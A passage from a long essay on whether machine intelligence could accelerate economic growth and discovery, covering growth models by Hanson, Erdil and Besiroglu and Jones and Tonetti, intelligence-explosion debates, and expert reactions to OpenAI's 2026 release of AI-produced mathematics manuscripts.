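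They also describe how faster machines could slow invention. Suppose each invention needs one step by a machine and one by a person. If machines finish their step almost at once, new products replace old ones so quickly that nobody earns enough from an invention to pay for the human step. Governments could presumably fund that step, so this seems to be a problem more for markets than for machine inventors.

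### Fast growth without machine inventors

Machine workers can transform growth even if machines never invent anything. The economist Robin Hanson quantified this effect in his 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. He had announced a first version, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, on a mailing list for futurists in 1998.

In Hanson's simplest model, four things produce output: general technology, labour, ordinary computers, and all other capital. Labour can come from people or from machines intelligent enough to replace them. While such machines are too expensive to compete with people, nobody builds them, and wages rise along with the economy. Once they are cheap enough, investors build as many as they can profitably use.

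Hanson chose cautious values. The human population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years. He also assumed that doubling every input less than doubles output. In his model, the economy grows by 4.3% a year without intelligent machines, doubling every 16 years, and by 45% a year with them, doubling every 18 months.

Technology improves no faster in the second case than in the first, because Hanson fixed the pace of progress in advance so that the result would not depend on an exotic theory of invention. Growth jumps because labour, which used to increase only as fast as the human population, now gets cheaper as fast as computers do. Falling computer prices account for about nine-tenths of the new growth rate. Growth does not accelerate after that, because higher output does not speed up invention in the model.

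For a tenfold increase in growth, then, it may not matter whether machines invent differently from people, or invent at all. But the result does depend on computer prices continuing to halve every two years. Without machine inventors, people would have to keep prices falling at that rate, and chip research has needed more and more researchers.

In one variation of Hanson's model, some jobs always required a human, for example because customers valued the status of human service. If those jobs kept a fifth of labour's original share, the economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18. Hanson also let machines take over jobs gradually. If people's advantage over computers were three times as great in a fairly hard job as in a fairly easy one, and output per person grew by 22% a year, machines could go from doing a quarter of all types of job to three-quarters in four years.

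In another variation he let technology improve with experience, so that the more an economy has produced, the better it becomes at producing. This does create a loop, and it makes the results extremely sensitive to the values chosen. He chose values that reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time when people do all the labour, with labour's share at 25% of output. Lowering the human share to 24.1% cut the doubling time to 13 months. At 24% there was no steady growth rate, and growth kept accelerating. It seems unlikely that the world economy depends so heavily on one percentage point, so a model with a strong loop probably can't give reliable dates or growth rates. Hanson left this version out of his main results.

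The machines in his model are subject to Malthusian conditions. Their number grows faster than the economy, so output per machine falls, as food per person did when a farming population grew faster than its technology improved. Human wages also fall, almost as fast as the price of computers, unless people highly value services that only other people can provide. People who own a steady share of the machines could still become much richer.

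Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar result with even less technology. In one of their models neither technology nor the price of computers improves at all, and output grows only because people spend part of it on more machines and more AI workers. They ask how cheap an AI worker has to be for the economy to grow by 30% a year. The answer depends on the saving rate s:

cost of one AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

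The cost estimate uses researcher Joseph Carlsmith's figure of about 10^15 calculations per second for the human brain. Chips that could do this much cost around $15,000 at 2023 prices. If AI software became as efficient as the brain, the economy would need to save only 20% of its output, about what Western countries have saved in the past.

This starting point is much more optimistic than the 8.3% in the earlier example, where an additional machine was no better value than today's average piece of capital. An AI worker that costs $15,000 and does the job of an average American would pay for itself within months.

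The result is very sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing speed. If the brain does 10^16 calculations per second, which is also within Carlsmith's range, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Chip prices for a given amount of computing had been halving roughly every 2.5 years, so about eight years of progress would bring the cost back down to $15,000. The calculation also leaves out the cost of a robot body. An industrial robot for a job such as spot welding cost about $100,000 in 2015, although mass production might make robots far cheaper.

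Erdil and Besiroglu partly accept a subtler objection. Doubling the human population doubles output because there are twice as many people to feed and house. If the number of machines doubled instead, each person would have to consume twice as much, and without new products they might not want to. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that most people live far less well than the richest, so output could rise enormously before anyone needed a new invention. That could sustain growth for a while, but if growth comes only from making more of the same products, it has to end when everyone has what the rich have now, and further growth would require inventors.

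They also estimate that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers. That is fewer than the 165 million or so people employed in the United States alone, but it is about 80 times the number of American researchers, which is about 1.2 million if 0.75% of workers do research, as in 1993. Machines could therefore transform research long before there were enough of them to transform production. Such an economy would fall in the first column of the earlier table, with a large one-off jump in technology but no lasting acceleration.

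### How likely economists think it is

By the 2020s there were enough models of this kind for Trammell and Korinek (2023) to review them in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. In an earlier version posted on a forum, they wrote that Sandberg's survey of singularity models mostly covered work that didn't connect AI to standard economics, and that they wanted to fill this gap. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the outcomes in the reviewed models range from a moderate acceleration of growth to infinite output at a finite date. The outcome depends on how well capital can replace labour, how many tasks machines take over, and how much they speed up research.

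Several of these writers have used the models to make forecasts. Davidson defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, enough to double output in about two years and eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu report that he gave it about a 30% chance of happening this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. He reasoned that AI would let capital replace labour and so restore the feedback that existed before birth rates fell.

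Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AGI arrives, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonable. Their definition is slightly stricter than Davidson's because world output has to exceed its previous peak by 30% within a year, so a recovery from a disaster doesn't count. In their introduction, they give about even odds to the whole sequence of widespread automation followed by explosive growth. These estimates are consistent only if they think AGI this century is close to certain, which they don't argue for in the paper.

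They base their estimate on the loop between output and research, the low cost of AI workers, and the argument that even a temporary burst of growth could be enough. If automation raised output 100-fold in less than about 17 years and then had no further effect, growth would still average over 30% a year over that period.

The best general argument against expecting AI to accelerate growth is that electricity, cars and computers all changed how people live without accelerating growth in rich countries. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that this is a good reason to doubt similar predictions about most new technologies. They think AI that can replace workers is an exception, because labour is the one major input to production that people can't increase by saving. A fusion reactor would make energy cheaper, but people could already build more power stations. Their argument applies Alexander's point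 about the tractor to the whole economy.

The point seems right, but it leaves open whether anything else would be as hard to multiply as labour. Erdil and Besiroglu consider land and energy. People have built on only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and by their estimate the sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. So output could grow around 100-fold before either ran out, even with no gain in efficiency.

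They also make a rougher estimate from the history of growth. Since farming began, growth rates have risen about 30-fold, and one new obstacle appeared along the way, the limit on how fast populations grow. From this they derive a 40% chance that another obstacle would appear before growth rose a further tenfold. They then settle on a lower figure because 0.68 seems to them an easy threshold to pass. A single case is weak evidence, and the 40% is best taken as a reminder that another obstacle could appear without anyone foreseeing it, as the last one did.

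The speed at which people can build things may also limit growth. Growth of 30% a year requires factories, power stations and chips to multiply at about that rate. The fastest precedent Erdil and Besiroglu mention is China, which sustained about 10% a year and peaked at about 15%. They think doubling that peak is plausible if AI helps with the construction. But China was mostly copying technology from elsewhere, so a country at the technological frontier might find even 15% difficult.

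Governments might also choose to prevent it. Erdil and Besiroglu judge this unlikely, because the gains from AI would be so large and countries would fear falling behind. They compare it to Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machines. Smugglers got both out from the 1780s onwards, and Britain gave up the bans in the 1840s. But Britain was trying to keep technology from foreigners who wanted it, whereas most governments could want a limit on AI. Erdil and Besiroglu mention nuclear arms control as a closer comparison, since countries do coordinate on it, though imperfectly.

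They call each of their nine objections unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth by itself. The chance that at least one of them does could still be high, but they reply that the objections are related. For example, if AI turned out to be less useful than expected, firms would adopt it more slowly and governments would find it easier to restrict. This makes the combined risk lower than it would be if the objections were independent, so they end at even odds of explosive growth.

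The agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them assume that machines can do whatever people do, that the economy can build machines without limit, and that doubling the inputs roughly doubles the output. Those assumptions nearly guarantee the result. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the underlying theory has a good record because it explains why growth accelerated while technology limited the size of the population, why that acceleration ended in the mid-20th century, and why long-run growth has never gone much above 3% a year. But economists knew about these patterns when they built the theory, so its fit with the past doesn't test whether it would hold in an economy without human workers.

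Davidson's 30% and Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds come from similar equations. The estimates probably differ because the researchers disagree about how far to trust a model outside the conditions in which anyone has tested it.

In these models, each machine researcher counts as some number of human ones, so machines never have better ideas than people do. Erdil and Besiroglu list the value of superhuman intelligence as an open question. They offer only a rough intuition that a brain twice as large might be worth four times as much, and add that even this could be naive.

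## 2008 to 2026: whether machines could find ideas that no number of people could

Growth models that count each machine researcher as some number of human ones assume that enough people could find any idea a machine finds. This is literally true of any idea that somebody can check. For example, a large enough crowd could find any mathematical proof 1,000 characters long, written with 50 different symbols, by checking all of the roughly 10^1,699 possible strings of that length. But if ten billion people had each checked a billion strings a second since the Big Bang, they would have checked only about 4 × 10^36. The serious question is therefore whether a number of people that could actually exist would find the same ideas as machines.

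A machine that differed from people only in degree could still be out of reach in this sense. Suppose research talent follows a bell curve, which nobody has shown. The most talented of a million people would then be about 4.8 standard deviations above the average, of a billion about 6, and of a trillion about 7. Finding one person 10 standard deviations above the average would take about 10^23 people. But people work together, so a community isn't limited to what its most talented member could do alone. Much of the disagreement since 2008 has been about how far collaboration can make up for the lack of a better mind.

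### Faster, more numerous or better

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three ways in which a machine could far outperform people:

- **Speed.** It does everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- **Numbers.** It consists of many minds, organised so well that together they outperform any existing institution.
- **Quality.** It is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

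Bostrom thought numbers were sometimes a poor substitute for quality. An office building full of hack writers would probably not produce the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which Marcel Proust wrote alone. Novels are an awkward comparison with invention, however, because an inventor can take over someone else's half-finished design much more easily than a novelist can take over a half-finished novel.

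Bostrom also argued that each kind of superintelligence could eventually build the other two. People may likewise be able to build a machine that is better than they are. If so, they could reach its ideas indirectly, and those ideas would be beyond only people working without the machine.

Bostrom's account of growth doesn't distinguish between better designers and more designers. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets out Bostrom's equation, in which intelligence improves at a rate equal to design effort divided by the difficulty of the next improvement. Bostrom weights effort by its quality, so a better designer counts as some number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli's model of AI research, by contrast, treats the quality and number of researchers separately.

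### Apes, humans and culture

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for several weeks on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for, about whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to rewrite its own program might go from below human level to far above it in weeks or even hours. Hanson expected no such jump. He thought that powerful minds, like productive economies, consist of many modest improvements from many places. In a 2010 post, he compared intelligence to what makes a city good. He argued that a good city gets thousands of separate things right, and that nobody expects one city to discover a grand theory of cities and leave the others behind.

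If Hanson is right, a large enough crowd can supply the modest improvements, and enough ordinary researchers can match a brilliant machine. Yudkowsky's best evidence against this is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's but has much the same parts, and the two lineages separated only six or seven million years ago. Yet no number of chimpanzees would have built a steam engine. A fairly small change in brains made a difference that adding more chimpanzees can't make up, so another change of that size might put machines as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees.

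Yudkowsky developed the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Natural selection is blind and slow, so if better brains had become drastically harder to design, each improvement should have taken far longer than the last. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He concluded that brain improvements had not yet reached steeply diminishing returns by the time humans evolved. Selection for intelligence may have become stronger along the way, which weakens this inference. Yudkowsky discussed that possibility himself.

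Hanson explained the gap between apes and humans mostly by culture. Humans became able to copy what others had learned, so knowledge accumulated from one generation to the next. A person who grew up alone on an island wouldn't invent the steam engine. Tasmania fits this explanation, since its people lost skills in isolation despite having the same kind of brain as everyone else.

Paul Christiano further objected in 2018 that evolution was never selecting apes for their ability to develop technology, so that ability could appear suddenly as a side effect of other changes. AI companies select for useful abilities from the start, which should make a similar jump less likely.

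Culture can't be the whole explanation, since chimpanzees live in groups too and accumulate very little. Some change in the brain must have made human culture possible. The main question is whether minds cross a threshold like that only once. If they do, a machine that can learn from the human record and add to it has already crossed it and would differ from people only in degree.

### Deutsch on universal explainers

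The physicist David Deutsch thinks there was one threshold and that people have passed it. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that anyone could explain. Computing has a similar threshold. A pocket calculator can do only a few tasks, but a computer that can run any program can compute whatever any other computer can, given enough time and memory.

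The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that parts of reality might be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch answers that if we lack only speed or memory, we can get both from computers, as we have long got them from pencil and paper. If the claim is that we lack something else, he thinks it amounts to an appeal to the supernatural. He thinks a machine that could invent would be a person, and could differ from us only in speed and memory.

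Deutsch has a good argument that people could understand any idea, but a much weaker one that they would eventually find any idea. A clerk with pencil and paper can do any calculation a supercomputer can, but a billion billion operations, which take the largest machines about a second, would take a clerk doing one a second about 30 billion years. Similarly, Deutsch's theory allows for a mind a million times faster than ours, which would do a million years of human thinking in a year.

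The universality he claims is also a conjecture. Nobody has found a subject in which people are demonstrably unable to make progress. That is some evidence for the conjecture, but if people had such a blind spot, they might not notice it.

In a 2012 essay for *Aeon*, Deutsch added that improving programs that extrapolate from data would not lead to AGI, because creating a new explanation is different from extrapolating. He thought AGI would first require a breakthrough in philosophy.

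### Chalmers's premises and Thorstad's doubts

Chalmers's reconstruction of Good's argument has three premises, each of which assumes that nothing such as a disaster or a deliberate ban gets in the way:

1. Before long, there will be AI as intelligent as people.
2. If there is, AI more intelligent than any person will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any person, far more intelligent AI will follow soon after that.

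By "far more intelligent" he meant at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

He defended the second premise by arguing that people will probably build human-level AI by a method they can extend, such as writing better programs. Having a child also produces a human-level mind, but that method can't be extended. The third premise depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, the machines will be nearly 11 times as intelligent after 25 generations.

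As evidence, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person. He thought their design abilities differed by a relatively small amount, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that gains would stay proportionate through many rounds. Chalmers also switches between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

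Chalmers could answer the second objection by dropping intelligence and basing the argument on design ability alone, an option he mentions himself. But it isn't obvious that Turing's computers had any design ability, or that Turing's own was only slightly above average. The first objection seems harder to answer. Chalmers's argument requires proportionate gains to continue until machines are as far above us as we are above mice, and nobody knows how many rounds of improvement that would take.

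More broadly, Thorstad objects that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim without the evidence to match. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it. The careless fish near the surface are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, and in the 2000s it produced fewer than one. He expects machine researchers to face the same diminishing returns.

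The pond can also illustrate the opposite view. If some fish live deeper than any human line can reach, more people with the same lines will never catch them, but a machine with a longer line might. The machine would eventually run out of fish too, though people still couldn't have caught the deep ones. Thorstad's doubts therefore count heavily against a long acceleration but much less against machines having ideas that people couldn't, because that would require only a single jump.

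He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear growth in Elo rating, the standard measure of a player's strength. However, an extra 400 Elo points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so the same results look exponential when measured in odds. It is unclear whether points or odds would be the right measure of intelligence.

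### Chollet on civilisation as a self-improving system

The AI researcher François Chollet (2012) reached a similar conclusion from the history of science. In *The Singularity is not coming*, he argued that scientific progress is linear even though the resources behind it grow exponentially. He estimated that the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, yet physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940.

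To explain this, he simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each had a random impact from 0 to 100 and required a random amount of effort from 0 to 100. Researchers came to the field one after another, each with 100 points of effort, and took the best discoveries still available. On average, the first researcher's discoveries had a total impact of 801, the second's 310 and the third's 246.

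Chollet then imagined an AI system that researches AI and adds every discovery to itself. Its accumulated knowledge speeds up its work, but each discovery is worth less than the last by a constant factor. If each is worth 80% of the one before, all the discoveries together can never be worth more than five times the first. So if speed is proportional to total knowledge, the system never becomes more than five times as fast. Each new discovery still adds less, and by the 21st, progress has fallen to about 6% of its original rate.

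This result follows from assuming that the total value of all discoveries is finite. The simulation doesn't really support a constant factor either. The second researcher achieved 61% less than the first, but the third achieved only 21% less than the second. Every researcher in the simulation has 100 points of effort, and no discovery takes more than that, so any researcher could make any discovery. If a discovery took 500 points and nobody could divide up the work, no number of these researchers would make it. Chollet's model therefore assumes that no idea is out of reach.

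However, Chollet ends the essay by advising researchers to found new fields, because imagination matters more than intelligence and hard work, which the world already has in vast supply. If he is right, adding more ordinary effort isn't a reliable way to get the most important ideas. He answers that new fields also get harder to find, but he models them with the same simulation.

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), Chollet added that a single brain achieves little on its own. He argued that most human intelligence is in language, books, tools and institutions, which civilisation has used to improve itself for thousands of years without an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky replied the same year that people had improved everything in this loop except their brains, so its history is a poor guide to what would happen if brains improved too. Yudkowsky seems to be right, but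 his reply shows only that the past can't settle the matter, and Chollet's point about tools and institutions would also apply to machine researchers.

### The 722 manuscripts

For most of this period there was no machine research to test these arguments on. As late as February 2026, Martin Hairer, who holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, said he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea or concept (*These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, The Indian Express, 2026).

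Mathematics changed quickly after that. In May, an AI model answered a well-known question of Paul Erdős's with what Quanta Magazine describes as the first historically significant proof to come from AI. OpenAI announced ten more results in August. In September, it announced a solution to a case of the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. On 6 October, it released 722 manuscripts.

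According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a product anyone can buy. The model that produced the results remained unreleased. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) says that most of the work came from a single prompt, which told the model to solve the problem even if it was "open".

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give most of the figures in this table.

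| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Open problems given to the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a claimed result | 372 |
| Of these, fully solved according to OpenAI | 63% |
| Of these, solved in special cases | 27% |
| Manuscripts released | 722 |
| Manuscripts withdrawn within days | 3 |
| Manuscripts repaired within days | 14 |
| Results with a complete formal proof | 42% |

The model produced claimed results on about 9% of the problems and claimed full solutions to about 6%. Most of the results are general proofs, and only 21% are counterexamples, which a computer might find by searching through cases.

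A formal proof here means one written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Counts of how many results have a formal proof differ. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted formal proofs for 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%, soon after the release.

A complete formal proof can still prove the wrong statement, so somebody has to check that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for the new results. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and colleagues found that the Lean proof for Navier-Stokes did not match the paper it came with. Hansen thought the Lean version probably did solve the problem,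 but by a different argument.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Three out of 722 is a low rate, but it counts only the errors found within days. The same article reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his field, found seven relevant, and noted that only one had a formal proof.

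Mathematicians disagreed about the release. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release had begun a new era for mathematics.

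Most of the results will probably hold up, though the ones with formal proofs are safer to rely on. Even if half of the claimed full solutions turned out to be wrong, one model would have solved more than a hundred open problems within weeks. That is very strong evidence that machines can do research faster and more cheaply than people.

### Found sooner, or out of reach?

The result on the Riemann hypothesis is probably the best candidate for an idea out of human reach. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the spacing of prime numbers, which depends on where the zeta function equals zero. Mathematicians knew that all the zeros in question lie within a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver at each edge of the strip, which became thinner higher up. The model's 199-page proof rules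 them out in the outer eighth on each side, at every height, and the proof has a formal version.

The result astonished experts. The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, said "no one ever imagined [it] would be proved without also getting" the full hypothesis. Many of the best mathematicians of the last century and a half had worked on the problem, so a lack of people is a poor explanation for why it was still open. But the method is more familiar than the result, since the manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing techniques compatible.

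Other results look similar. The May proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and people substantially improved on it within weeks. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Another August result finished a problem that the computer scientist Henry Yuen had partly solved in 2016. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof starts where his paper stopped and gets further with techniques that specialists in two other fields probably already knew between them.

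The model seems to have had an advantage here that Bostrom's distinction between numbers and quality doesn't capture well. A community can know everything a proof requires without any one member knowing enough to see the proof. A single machine that has read all the fields can combine them. People could in principle do the same by talking to each other, but they would have to know whom to ask and what to ask.

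The ingredients already existed, but that doesn't prove that people would have combined them, since many great human discoveries also combined known ideas. Later, on 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The clearest testimony about what people could have done comes from the physicist Edward Witten, who says of Balaban's programme in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s."

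Experts disagree about what the proof achieves. A committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI said in November that it was satisfied. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official statement of the Millennium Prize problem specifically excludes the weak kind of existence proof that OpenAI produced. Witten's remark holds either way, because it is about how hard the work was.

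If Witten is right, a larger group of people would have found the idea before the machine did. But he asked for ten Balabans, and perhaps no number of ordinary mathematicians would equal one Balaban, just as perhaps no number of first-year students would equal Alec Radford. So his remark supports Hanson's view that more inventors would have been enough, provided they were already exceptional.

None of these results shows an idea beyond human reach. Those that specialists have examined look like ideas people could have found, given more time or more people with the right combination of knowledge. Nobody can say whether people would have needed ten years or two hundred to find the Riemann result.

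There is also no sign so far of ideas that people can't understand. The Yang-Mills committee wrote that it did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof, but it had only had a few weeks to study it. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the clever new ideas in the October papers could do all sorts of new things with them. Lean makes a stronger test possible, because it can show that a theorem is true before anybody understands why. A formally proved theorem that still baffled specialists after decades of study would be real evidence against Deutsch.

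The model claimed no result on about 3,600 of the problems, and OpenAI hasn't published which ones. These failures might be as informative as the successes. If most of those problems had few existing techniques to combine, the model's strength would lie in drawing on more knowledge than any one person has. Witten expects the unsolved half of the Yang-Mills problem to take much longer because there is no earlier work like Balaban's to build on.

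### Whether prediction leads to new theories

Solving open problems is only one kind of discovery. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that AI trained to predict data will get better at working within existing theories without producing new ones. James Clerk Maxwell replaced a patchwork of laws about electricity and magnetism with four equations that implied the existence of radio waves, which nobody had yet detected. A system trained on the measurements of the time might have predicted them all perfectly without discovering radio waves.

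The article's best example is the physician William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in nineteenth-century London and found that they were most common on low ground. He thought this was because bad air collected there, but it was because low-lying districts were closer to the polluted Thames. An AI system trained on Farr's records could have predicted deaths better than he did, but it would have had trouble finding the real cause because he had organised his data around air.

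This is a fair objection to a machine that only predicts from a fixed set of data, but it is less convincing for machines that can choose what to look at. In 1866, Farr himself came to accept that water spread cholera after comparing deaths by water supply, so he needed different data rather than a different kind of mind. The mathematical results also show that a system first trained to predict text can later produce proofs that are not in that text.

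These results don't show that AI can produce a theory like Maxwell's. Nearly all the best-known ones answer questions that people had already asked. There may be exceptions. Several mathematicians suspected that OpenAI's model had posed some of the more specialised questions itself, because they doubted that anyone at the company would have thought of them. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer when a magazine asked about this.

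Outside mathematics, too, current systems seem weaker at coming up with ideas than at carrying them out. A November article in the Hindustan Times describes a Zurich project in which AI agents write economics papers on the effects of government policies. An AI checker found at least one severe error in 842 of 1,000 papers. A comparison with published papers found that the AI papers differed mostly in their ideas, not their execution. In a separate study, an AI referee judged that AI papers did better in crowded fields, where there was more research to digest, while human papers were equally good in all fields. That fits the pattern in mathematics, although an AI referee may be a poor judge of originality.

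## 2017 to 2026: what would still limit progress if machines did the inventing

If machines are better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research, their weakness at choosing could hold back everything else. People who doubt that AI will cause explosive growth often argue this way. They think machine inventors would relieve the shortage of minds, but something else would then limit research, such as computing power, laboratory time or the willingness of hospitals to try a new treatment.

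Aghion, Jones and Jones included this argument in their 2017 paper, which also shows how full automation could lead to singular growth. As machines improve at a task, it gets cheaper and takes up a smaller share of spending. Most spending then goes to tasks that are essential but hard to improve, and those tasks determine how fast the economy can grow. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who pointed out that a string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago.

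### How well one task can stand in for another

How much the slow tasks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If one research task becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, researchers use about σ% less of it relative to the other.

When σ is above 1, doing more of the other tasks can make up for one done badly. When σ is below 1, it can't, and even an infinite amount of one task leaves total output finite. When σ is 0, the scarcest task alone determines total output, just as a carmaker that has run out of engines can't build more cars with spare wheels.

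With σ at 0.5, research output behaves like average speed over a fixed route. If a driver who used to cover the whole route at 50 km/h can now cover half of it instantly, the average speed rises to 100 km/h. That is the most the driver can gain by speeding up only that half.

### The ceiling on research output

The driving example leaves out one source of improvement. When machines take over a research task, the people who used to do it can move to the tasks that are left.

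Suppose all tasks matter equally and people start out spread evenly across them. Machines then take over a share m of the tasks and do unlimited amounts of them. Those tasks no longer hold anything back, which multiplies research output by (1−m)^(−σ/(1−σ)). Each remaining task also gets 1/(1−m) times as many people as before. Multiplying the two effects gives the most that research output can rise:

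ceiling = (1−m)^(−1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli derives the same ceiling from the task model of Aghion and colleagues. With σ = 0.5 and half of the tasks automated, each effect doubles output, so output can rise at most fourfold.

| Share of tasks machines do (m) | σ = 0.5, people stay put | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 27 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 10 billion |

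Research output gets near its ceiling only with a great many machines. If machines do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.5, 100 machine researchers per human researcher raise output 55-fold, and 1,000 raise it 93-fold. If machines could do every task, 1,000 per human would raise it about 1,000-fold.

Going from 90% to 99% automation raises the ceiling on the speed-up by the same factor as going from zero to 90%. A company could therefore automate most of its research and see only a moderate speed-up, then a much larger one when it automated the small remainder.

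By the same formula, if machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks every year, the ceiling rises by about 4% a year when σ is 0.5. American research effort has grown at about that rate for decades without making technology advance any faster, so progress would accelerate only if automation sped up.

### Weak links in the American economy

The same reasoning applies to the production of goods. In 1993, the same year as his population model, Michael Kremer published a model of production in which failure at one task can ruin the whole product. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*. Economists now often call such tasks weak links.

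Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how much weak links have mattered. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate how far machines had taken over each task in different years. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

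Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and estimated that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. They calculated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but never taken over any new tasks, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would have disappeared. Most growth came from giving machines more tasks, because weak links soon limit the gains from improving machines at the tasks they already do.

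Jones and Tonetti call the ChatGPT step a "heroic measurement", and their results depend heavily on it. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the machines' yearly advantage in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. σ is also uncertain. They cite a 2025 estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between machines and workers, but that estimate is for producing goods, and research tasks could be easier or harder to substitute.

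When σ is this low, even infinite productivity at some tasks raises total output surprisingly little. Software accounts for about 2% of American output. Free and unlimited software would raise output by 2% if σ is 0.5, and by about 0.9% if it is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider unlimited automation of all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy. This would raise output by only about 19% if σ is 0.3.

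This calculation leaves the replaced workers idle, however. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and were as productive as the people already there, the same equations would give a gain of about 48%. If σ were 0.75, output would more than triple even with the workers idle. The 19% estimate is therefore a poor guide to what automating all cognitive work would do. The estimate also leaves out any inventions the machines made, which would matter most in the long run.

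### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti include inventions by letting machines take over tasks in research as well as in production. More automation leads to more ideas, better ideas improve the machines, and firms then find it worthwhile to automate more. In the idea production equation, they use λ = 1 and β = 3.

They simulate two futures. In one, AI continues the past pattern of automation in American business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have.

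| | AI continues the past | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain of machines over people at a task | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Remaining human tasks that machines take over in the first year | 1.7% | 4% |
| Loop strength | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth in income per person at the start (2020) | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | almost 10% in 2040 |
| Infinite income | not before 2100, if ever | before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

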